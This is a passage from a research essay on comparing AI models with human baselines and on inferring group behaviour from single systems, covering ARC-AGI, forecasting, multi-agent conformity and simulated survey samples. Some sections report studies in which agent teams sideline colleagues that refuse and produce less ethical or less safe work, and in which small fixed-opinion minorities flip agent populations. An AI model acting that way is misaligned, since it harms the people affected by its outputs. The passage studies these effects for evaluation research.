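The choice of human baseline sometimes makes little difference. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five annotators answered the same 300 questions. Their scores ranged from 84.33% to 86.67%, with a mean of 85.27% and a median of 84.67%, so comparing a model with any of these would lead to nearly the same conclusion. Comparing it with the annotators' majority vote might lead to a different one. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. If every mistake were shared by exactly three annotators who chose the same wrong answer, the majority would be right on only about 76% of questions, worse than any single annotator.

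In *FlowBench*, a test of spatial reasoning published in November 2026, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and 71.3% of questions that involve a distance threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, ahead of the average person on both. But when two people had answered the same question, at least one was right 91% of the time, which falls between the model's two scores. These comparisons are rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

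Giving a panel credit for its best answer assumes that somebody can tell which answer is best. This is easy for a maze but not for a disputed diagnosis. A fair comparison would also let the model try several times and count its best attempt.

### Who the human is in ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle in the second version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that they tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people solved.

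People can therefore solve 100% of the puzzles, but individual attempts often failed. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, a figure that gives more weight to puzzles that more people tried. When Chollet and colleagues averaged by puzzle instead, the rate was 75%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the selection removed puzzles that nearly everyone failed. With the rejected puzzles included, the success rate was 62% of attempted grids.

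In May 2025 the best models scored 3%, below the human figure on any definition. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning entry in the competition whose results came out on 4 December 2026 scored 91.25%, far above the average human attempt but below the panel's 100%. A score of 70% would also have fallen between these two human averages.

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game for the first time. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level. The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the researchers rank the people who completed it by number of actions and take the upper median, such as the third of four. If that person needed $h$ actions and an AI system needed $a$,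 the system's score for the level is:

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. (The full formula also limits the reward for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight.)

Suppose four of ten people complete a level, in 20, 25, 40 and 80 actions. The baseline is 40. Under the same formula, capped at 100%, three of the ten people score 100%, one scores 25% and six score zero. Their mean score is 32.5% and their median is zero. An AI system that scored 50% would look half as good as a human on the leaderboard, even though it scored higher than seven of the ten people.

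Real levels are often easier for the participants than this one, since six or more people finished many of the games. There is also a reasonable case for ignoring failures. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, although people had at least twenty. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved, so some presumably gave up on a hard game to look for an easier one. The baseline is a fair estimate of what people can do if they persist, but it isn't the performance of an average member of the public. It may not match any one person's performance either, because the third-best player can differ from level to level.

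When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and lets it keep notes. Three days later, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by early December with an adapter from its provider. A system at 100% comfortably outperforms the average participant, since nearly half of the people who complete a level fall short of the baseline and those who give up score nothing. Whether a system at 62.7% also does depends on how many people failed each level.

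### Humanity's First Exam

A more recent test closely resembles the twenty-question example. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November, collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four raters answered each seed question correctly and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

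GPT-6.2 Astra had the best single-try score of the 18 models tested, 97.8%, which beat the average rater. But a majority vote of the four raters would be right on every seed question, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three raters got right. The model would lose to that vote unless all its mistakes were on the variants. If each model also gets four attempts and is scored on the best one, the top five solve every family and tie with the panel.

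The way the questions were selected makes the gap between 90.8% and 97.8% hard to interpret. The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if people did well on it. This is a sensible way to find models' weak spots, but the scores don't estimate how people and models compare on easy questions in general, where both would probably do better.

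The exam's main measure is stricter. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which GPT-6.2 Astra did for 92.4% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%. Neither number is comparable to the raters' 90.8%, because someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each question would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. A person who has understood one question in a family is likely to get the others right, so people's mistakes probably aren't independent and their true pass rate could be much higher than 21%. To measure it, researchers would have to give whole families to the same people.

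### Crowds of forecasters and successful programmers

In ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, models estimate the probability of future events. For the human comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, answered 200 questions. The benchmark takes each group's median forecast on each question and scores it as if a single participant had made it. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

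A crowd's combined forecast is usually better than most of its members' forecasts. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.11. The combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.02 is the variance of the five forecasts. The same algebra relates a model's distance from a country's mean to its distance from the country's people. The identity is exact for the crowd's mean, and the median usually behaves similarly. A model that scored 0.10 here would do better than the forecasters' average but worse than their combined forecast.

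In October 2025, the superforecasters' median still led the benchmark with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. This gap didn't show that GPT-4.5 was worse than a typical superforecaster, because the comparison didn't include any superforecaster's individual score. Models have improved a great deal since then.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human performance to measure tasks rather than to score people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected over 800 human attempts at tasks, mostly in software. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a time horizon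 of about 50 minutes, which later models have far exceeded.

Suppose ten programmers try a task. Four finish, in 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the other six give up after eight hours. The geometric mean of the four times is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8 hours. That figure covers only the programmers who finished, while most spent eight hours and failed. A model that succeeds on half of such tasks has a horizon of 2.8 hours, but its 50% success rate is higher than the programmers' 40%. A horizon therefore doesn't compare a model's reliability with a person's. Kwa and colleagues need the times only to order tasks by difficulty, so it makes sense to leave out people who quit or misunderstood the instructions.

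### Nobody is average at everything

The idea of an average human goes back to the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, who in 1835 described an "average man" with the mean value of every human trait. Quetelet treated this figure as the type of a nation, and individual differences from it as something like measurement errors. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected that a set of averages need not describe a possible individual. Averaging the corresponding sides of several right-angled triangles generally does not produce a right-angled triangle. For example, triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 are both right-angled, but their average has sides 4, 8 and 9, and 4² + 8² is 80, while 9² is 81.

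In 1952 Gilbert Daniels, a researcher for the US Air Force, checked how many of 4,063 pilots were average on all ten of a set of body measurements used in designing clothes. He counted a measurement as average if it was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 also had an average sleeve length. Three men were left after eight measurements, two after nine and none after all ten.

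Body measurements are correlated, so this search was more likely to find an average man than a search over unrelated traits would have been. If a quarter of people are average on each of ten independent traits, only about one in a million is average on all ten. When each of the ten traits is measured in standard deviations from its mean, it has a variance of 1, so a person's squared distance from the average man is 10 on average, whether or not the traits are correlated. The typical distance is about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2 standard deviations, and hardly anybody is close to zero.

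A model's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's, as GPT-5's scores in mathematics and memory showed. In this invented example, three people and a model have the same mean score.

| | Reading | Arithmetic | Planning | Memory | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Ben | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Cara | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Model | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 70 |

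All three people qualify for a job that requires a score of at least 50 in every area, but the model does not. The model would be better than any of them at a job that doesn't require memory. Describing the model as "human-level on average" is accurate but would mislead both employers.

Vision tests show how uneven an AI system's abilities can be. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) set 85 problems that require looking around an image repeatedly, such as counting faces or separate regions. Three people scored 97.6%, 96.5% and 94.1%. GPT-5.5 did best among six leading models with 10.6%, and it scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of problem. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models may do better on these problems, but their abilities are still uneven. On *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual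 abilities, yet no model answered more than 27.5% of the counting questions correctly.

Work usually needs several abilities at once, so a system with a high average score can still fail at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability. This standard doesn't depend on what an average person could do, and most people would presumably fail to meet it too.

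### The average human fallacy

So far the average human has been a benchmark for the model to beat. Some researchers instead treat a language model as an example of the average human, which is one reason for proposals to use models in place of survey respondents. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, uses the term "average human fallacy" for the assumption that models represent the average person. Lin argues that training should not be expected to produce an average person, because developers train models on vast but biased text, tune them to be accurate and helpful, and aim for better than average human performance.

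The two uses of the phrase are hard to reconcile. If a model far outperforms the average human on a task, its answers on that task are not an average human's answers.

A model's scores are not close to people's mean scores across many kinds of task, as they would be if the assumption were true. GPT-6 Astra scored 7 points above people on *FlowBench*'s relational questions and 14 above on its threshold questions, while GPT-5.5 scored more than 85 points below people on the problems for active observers. Averaging enough results like these might give a number close to the human mean, but only because large differences in opposite directions had cancelled out.

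The surveys by Santurkar and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues also count against the expectation that models hold average opinions. The models Tao and colleagues surveyed came closest to the averages of countries where only a small minority of the world's people live.

The assumption can be more accurate on narrower tasks. Lin accepts that models' responses closely match those of average people in many perceptual, linguistic and moral tasks. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a clear case of a model resembling a group more than its individual members. Four people and an automatic judge scored 168 images. Agreement was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each of the four people, but 0.73 with their majority verdict, which was higher than the kappa between any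 two of the people.

That last comparison is a little unfair to the annotators. A majority verdict cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person, so almost any competent judge will agree with it more than with an individual. Comparing each annotator with the other three combined is fairer, and gives correlations between 0.59 and 0.66. The judge's correlation with all four combined was 0.70. So the judge did slightly better at this task than another annotator might have, and agreed more with the consensus than with any individual. This is good evidence for using it to score images of this kind, but not for expecting it to share the annotators' other traits, such as their politics or their ability to count.

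### What evaluators report about their human baselines

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In a 2025 position paper, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues drew up a checklist from the measurement literature and applied it to 115 human baselines. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable claims about differences between people and models, including claims that a model is "super-human". Typical weaknesses were small or unrepresentative samples and tests that differed between the people and the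 models.

They recommend that evaluators first decide which people the claim is about, such as adults in general or practising doctors, and then recruit a representative sample large enough to detect a difference that matters. People and models should get the same questions, with comparable instructions and scoring. Evaluators should report the uncertainty in both the human and model results, and describe who took part, how they were recruited and what help they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, calls for much of the same information. Under this standard, evaluators should also justify the human summary figure if it is neither a mean nor the same measure they use for the model, as when they compare a model's average score with a panel's best answers.

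Such details are needed because "human level" refers to a different population, tested under different conditions, in each of the three game benchmarks that *VISTA* (2026) uses. ARC-AGI-3's baseline comes from 486 members of the public. GameWorld's comes from one computer science graduate student who was new to the games. AI GameStore recruited 106 people online and gave them two minutes per game.

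The number of people a baseline needs depends on the size of the gap between people and the model. The three people who took the exam for active observers averaged 96.1%. If they were a random sample of some population, a 95% confidence interval for that population's mean would extend roughly 4 points either way. Three people are therefore enough to show that people beat a model scoring 10.6%, but far too few to tell whether a model scoring 94% had caught up. Adding questions wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from how much people differ.

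### When the mean is the right number

The mean is still a useful baseline for totals, because a total is the mean multiplied by the number of people, whether or not any of them is average. Daniels's pilots show why a belt cut to the average waist might not suit a man of average height, but someone ordering leather for 4,063 belts needs only the men's average waist measurement.

A model can process more than the median worker but less than the mean. Suppose nine clerks each process 10 insurance claims an hour and a tenth clerk processes 60. The median is 10 and the mean is 15. A model that processes 12 claims an hour is faster than the median and faster than nine of the ten clerks. But the ten clerks together process 150 claims an hour, and ten copies of the model would process 120. An insurer that replaced the clerks with ten copies because the model beat the median would lose a fifth of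 its output.

Employers, governments and economists who want to know how much work a model could do across many tasks should compare its mean score with the human mean. This comparison works only if the tasks resemble those on the test, in similar proportions, and if the results add up, so that an extra success on one task makes up for a failure on another. It also depends on how people would otherwise divide the work. If a firm already sends each task to whoever does it best, the model should be compared with those specialists, because the mean over all employees is too low a baseline.

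When a project fails if any step fails, the average success rate per step doesn't determine how often the whole project succeeds. A person who succeeds at each step of a ten-step project 90% of the time, independently, finishes about 35% of such projects. A system that always succeeds at nine of the steps and always fails at the other has the same 90% average but never finishes a project.

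## From one system to a population of systems or people

Evaluators mostly test one AI system at a time. But companies run many copies of a model and often connect them in teams, and some researchers use a model in place of a sample of people. Using tests of a single system to predict what such a group will do risks the atomistic fallacy.

### Agents tested alone and agents that interact

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language model agents play the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In each interaction, two random agents pick a name from a list without seeing each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions but isn't told that it belongs to a larger group. Most experiments used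 24 agents and ten names, all single letters, and some used up to 200 agents or 26 names. With all four models tested, the groups settled on one shared name.

Some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters were interchangeable. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B showed no significant preference on their first move, yet groups of them favoured M because of how the agents reacted to past interactions.

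| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| It played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% |
| It played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | 54.9% |

The last two histories are the same except that M and Q are swapped. The agents chose Q 15.2% of the time after the first of these, so if they treated the letters alike, they would choose M 15.2% of the time after the second. They did not, so they had an individual bias that a test without any history couldn't reveal.

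In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) showed that a group's result can be predicted from individual behaviour if researchers measure enough of it. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents. Across eleven pairs of words, interaction sometimes amplified an agent's initial preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For example, Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" on its own, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

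Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that models may recognise the naming game from their training text and reproduce its known outcome. They also argue that the rules of the game make agreement almost inevitable. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that leakage could spoil some experiments but maintains that researchers can still study dynamics that arise from interaction. The objection is stronger against the finding of agreement than against the finding of collective bias. Training text about the game could account for players converging, but not for M beating Q. Groups also developed biases when the names were random strings.

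Group size matters too, because luck can decide the winner in a small group. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied a version of the game without points, in which one agent names an object and another takes note. The chance that a slightly favoured name wins is approximately:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/\alpha}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $m$ the number of names in each message, $\alpha$ how far a listener shifts towards what it hears, and $h$ the speakers' bias. If $h$ = 0.01, an undecided speaker's chance of saying the favoured name rises from 50% to 50.25%. With $m$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, that name then wins 54% of the time among 8 agents and practically always among 800. Ten thousand trials with a single agent would probably miss this bias, because their standard error is 0.5 percentage points, twice the size of the effect.

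Tanaka found the same pattern in GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800. As Tanaka points out, agreement among agents is therefore not in itself evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer.

Real agents usually communicate with only some of the other agents in their population. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents using the choice probabilities from the earlier study. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network, so the result from a group where any agent could meet any other usually held when contact was limited. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o agents settled on "she" in the unrestricted group but mostly on "he" when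 each had only four neighbours.

The network had a greater effect on how easily a minority could overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues had added agents that always used the rival name, and found that the share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. On Passaro and colleagues' most uneven network, the median share needed was 3% when these agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and 35% when they held the least connected. Testing an agent alone can't establish how well a group of its copies would resist manipulation, because that also depends on which agents interact.

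### Groups that contradict their members

Agents can also follow a majority whose opinion they wouldn't choose themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described nearly all the results:

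$$P(A)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr\}$$

The collective opinion $m$ runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to +1, when everyone supports A. The agent's own bias towards A is $h$, and $\beta$ measures how strongly it follows the majority. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the training penalty in reward modelling.)

Suppose $\beta$ = 2 and $h$ = 0.1. An agent picks A 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but less than 3% of the time when the group unanimously supports B. A large group that starts out supporting B therefore stays at about 96% support for B, even though every member leans towards A. If the bias is strong enough that agents facing an even split pick A more than about 74% of the time, the group moves to A.

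De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state collective misalignment, meaning that the group contradicts its members' own leaning, whether or not that leaning is good. They estimate that this state was possible for over 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and 30% with ChatGPT. Groups of 50 Gemma agents always recovered on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, but could get stuck on a question about gender. But a group needs a push to enter this state. In the paper's main illustration, the researchers temporarily added a large minority of 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50.

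### Teams that divide up the work

In the experiments so far, every agent had the same task. Companies more often give agents different jobs, so individual results can mislead in another way. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model in ten consulting and two software tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals, but a single agent's consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a 1-to-7 scale.

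Single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. In the teams, agents that refused had little effect because their colleagues stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. With refusals excluded, the gap between single agents and teams was still 2.27 points. An AI judge gave these scores, but human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

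*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the gap was hard to predict. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. When a manager and eight coders replaced a single agent, the share of sepsis cases caught fell by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, but by about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points. Testing Mythos Preview's teams only on the news task would therefore not have revealed their large drop on the sepsis task.

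The coders tended to keep to their own modules. The teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and when they found the harm, they fixed it less often. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these differences account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety specification reliably brought the teams back to single-agent levels on that task.

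The instructions also set a cost limit that made it impossible to catch nearly every case, so a lower safety score isn't simply a mistake here. The teams balanced safety and cost differently from the single agent. All five models were versions of Claude, so teams of other models might behave differently.

### One model and its many copies

Copies of a model can fail together even if they never communicate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1% chance of getting a decision wrong. The average number of errors is 10 whether or not the errors are linked, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. But links between errors can greatly change the chance of a disaster in which many copies fail at once.

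| How the copies err | Average number of errors | Chance of no errors | Chance that all 1,000 err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| Half the errors come from a flaw that affects all copies at once | 10 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Always together | 10 | 99% | 1% |

A bank that can absorb 30 wrong decisions a day is unlikely to exceed that limit with independent copies. With fully linked copies, it would see no errors on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 errors on the other day. Checking one copy's work with others also helps much less when errors are linked. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 0.03% of the time when the copies are independent and 1% of the time when they are fully linked.

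A model that scores 99% on a test might have a 1% chance of failing each question, or it might always fail the same 1% of questions. In the second case, copies of the model fail together when they receive the same question, but not when they receive unrelated questions. An ordinary test score doesn't distinguish the two cases, but evaluators can distinguish them by repeating each question.

Using models from different companies may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Shared training need not explain the whole difference, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people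 as well. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

Different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for metaphors about time, and most of the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Any one of these metaphors might be good, and the lack of variety is visible only in the whole set.

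In the experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers of very short stories could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Both results can be true because quality was measured one story at a time, while diversity is a property of the collection. The help might therefore suit a magazine that needs one story but not the editor of an anthology.

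### One model in place of many people

A lack of variety in a model's answers is a particular problem for researchers who want the model to stand in for a human population. In a simulated survey sample, a researcher describes a different person in each prompt, has the model answer as that person, and analyses the answers as if they came from human respondents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 descriptions based on real participants in American surveys and found that its answers reproduced many of the relations between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes. They claimed that a suitably prompted model could imitate the distribution of answers in many different groups, not just the average.

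Later studies support the claim about averages better than the claim about distributions. Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, had GPT-4 answer a ten-question personality test 1,000 times as an American adult in English and 1,000 times as a South Korean adult in Korean. GPT-4, which they tested in 2023, correctly gave the Americans higher scores on all five traits. But its scores were generally too high and varied much less than people's, as these standard deviations show.

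| Trait, American respondents | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.90 | 0.99 |
| Agreeableness | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.64 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 2.84 | 0.81 |
| Openness | 2.14 | 1.05 |

The missing variation also distorts comparisons between groups. The real gap in conscientiousness between the two countries was 1.38 points, and GPT-4's was 1.00. But psychologists usually divide such gaps by the standard deviation, which makes GPT-4's gap about twice as large as the real one (1.10 against 0.56). A researcher who used the simulation to plan a study might recruit about 13 people per country when detecting the real difference would take about 50.

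The remaining variation was also the wrong kind, because Niszczota and colleagues produced it by setting the temperature to its maximum. The two questions about emotional stability had an alpha of 0.73 in the original human study but only 0.19 in the simulated American data, so a simulated respondent's answer to one question did little to predict its answer to the other.

These prompts specified only a nationality, but fuller descriptions don't seem to restore enough of the variety. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT detailed profiles and asked how warmly each person felt towards various social groups. The averages were close to those of a real survey, but the answers varied too little, and relations between variables often differed from the real ones. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) also found that models asked to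 speak for demographic groups understated the differences within those groups.

### Default collapse

Post-training may be one cause. Argyle and colleagues used an early model without the training on human preferences that chatbots now receive. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model's default, the view it expresses when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one, from its steerability, its ability to adopt a different view on request. Such training could narrow either. They use the term "default collapse" for a default that concentrates on one perspective. This needn't matter much for simulated samples as long as the model remains steerable.

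To test whether it does, they used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 towards each end of each dimension, then tested them on new questions. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow instructions to answer from either side.

| Share of new questions | Before training | After training |
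|---|---|---|
| Model can answer from either side on request | 88% | 0.9% |
| Model can identify which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% |

By the end, the models chose the trained side by default on practically every question. Their written answers shifted less. When the models were told to argue for the untrained side in their own words, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. This is of little help to survey researchers, since most survey questions are multiple choice.

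In another experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of which three quarters favoured one side and a quarter favoured the other. Under the strongest training pressure, the resulting language models chose the majority side by default on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous data (92%). With a 55–45 split, they chose it on 70%. A model's default can therefore make a divided group of annotators look almost unanimous.

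The loss of steerability was reversible. A little extra training in matching answers to perspectives raised steerability to over 90% and left the default mostly intact. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one value at a time, whereas developers combine many goals, so ordinary chatbots may lose much less steerability. A researcher planning a simulated survey should still check whether the model can give less common answers when a profile calls for them.

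### Where individual results add up

Upward inference, from individuals to a population, still works when the sample is representative and the question is about a total or an average. Opinion polls rely on this, and the same is true of AI systems that work separately. If a chatbot will handle a million customer conversations and evaluators find errors in 1% of a random sample of 2,000, they can expect about 10,000 errors in total, give or take roughly 4,400, provided the customers and the software stay much the same.

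Interaction makes prediction harder, but individual tests can still help if they include the influence of other agents. De Marzo and colleagues measured how single agents responded to majorities of different sizes and used the results to calculate which groups could get stuck. They then started groups with 95% of the agents on the side they leaned against. The calculation correctly predicted for which pairs of opinions the groups would stay on that side and for which they would recover.

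## When an inference between levels is valid

Inferences from groups to individuals can be sound. A few need only arithmetic, and the rest depend on assumptions that researchers can state and sometimes check.

### What the totals guarantee

Suppose the same annotators make two comparisons, and 70% prefer the cautious answer in one and 80% in the other. Then 30% rejected it once and 20% rejected it once, so at most 50% rejected it at all, and at least 50% preferred it both times. No more than 70% can have done so. The true share is between 50% and 70%, whatever the annotators are like. For any two shares $a$ and $b$:

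$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{share choosing it both times}\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

The limits tighten as people approach unanimity.

| Prefer it in one comparison | Prefer it in the other | Prefer it in both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0–50% |
| 70% | 80% | 50–70% |
| 90% | 90% | 80–90% |
| 99% | 98% | 97–98% |

The minimum share of annotators who must side with the majority every time falls as the number of comparisons grows. If 95% of annotators side with the majority on each of ten comparisons, at least half side with it on all ten. With twenty comparisons, it's possible that no annotator sides with it on all twenty.

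The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis applied this reasoning to Robinson's problem in 1953. Cho and Manski's *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (2008) reproduces their example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of these, 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. If every nonwhite woman was a domestic servant, 6,073 white women were too, and if no nonwhite woman was, all 33,674 servants were white. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of white women were therefore domestic servants. For nonwhite women, the totals allow anything from 0% to 100%.

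If a group makes up a share $X$ of the population and a share $T$ of everyone has some property, the group's own rate $\beta$ must satisfy:

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\right)\le\beta\le\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{T}{X}\right)$$

An overall rate usually doesn't usefully limit the possible rate within a small group, but it can when the annotators are nearly unanimous. If a tenth of annotators are doctors and 98% of all annotators approve of an answer, at least 80% of the doctors approve. If only 80% of all annotators approve, the doctors' approval rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

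Splitting the data into smaller units can also help. In an invented example, a developer knows the make-up of two batches of annotators and how each batch voted, but not how any individual annotator voted.

| | Experts | Laypeople | Votes for the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Batch 2 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The bottom row alone is consistent with any rate of cautious votes among experts. But batch 1 has only five laypeople, so experts cast between 35 and 40 of its cautious votes. In batch 2 they cast between 0 and 5. Altogether, 35 to 45 of the 50 experts, or 70–90%, voted for the cautious answer.

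### Ecological regression and King's method

The developer has to make an assumption to get a single number from that range. Ecological regression, which the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953, fits a straight line through the units and extends it to an imaginary unit with only one kind of person. Here, the cautious vote rises from 20% to 80% as the share of experts rises from 10% to 90%. Extending the line gives 87.5% for a batch of only experts and 12.5% for a batch with none.

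This inference works if experts' average caution is the same in every batch, and so is laypeople's. More exactly, each group's average behaviour must be unrelated to both its share of a unit and the unit's size (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026, *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*). Goodman warned that this condition holds only in very special circumstances.

Suppose stricter instructions made everyone in batch 1 more cautious, so that 35 of its experts and all five of its laypeople voted for the cautious answer, while in batch 2 no experts and ten laypeople did. The totals are the same as before, but the experts' true rate is 70%. Regression overestimates this rate because it attributes the effect of the instructions to expertise.

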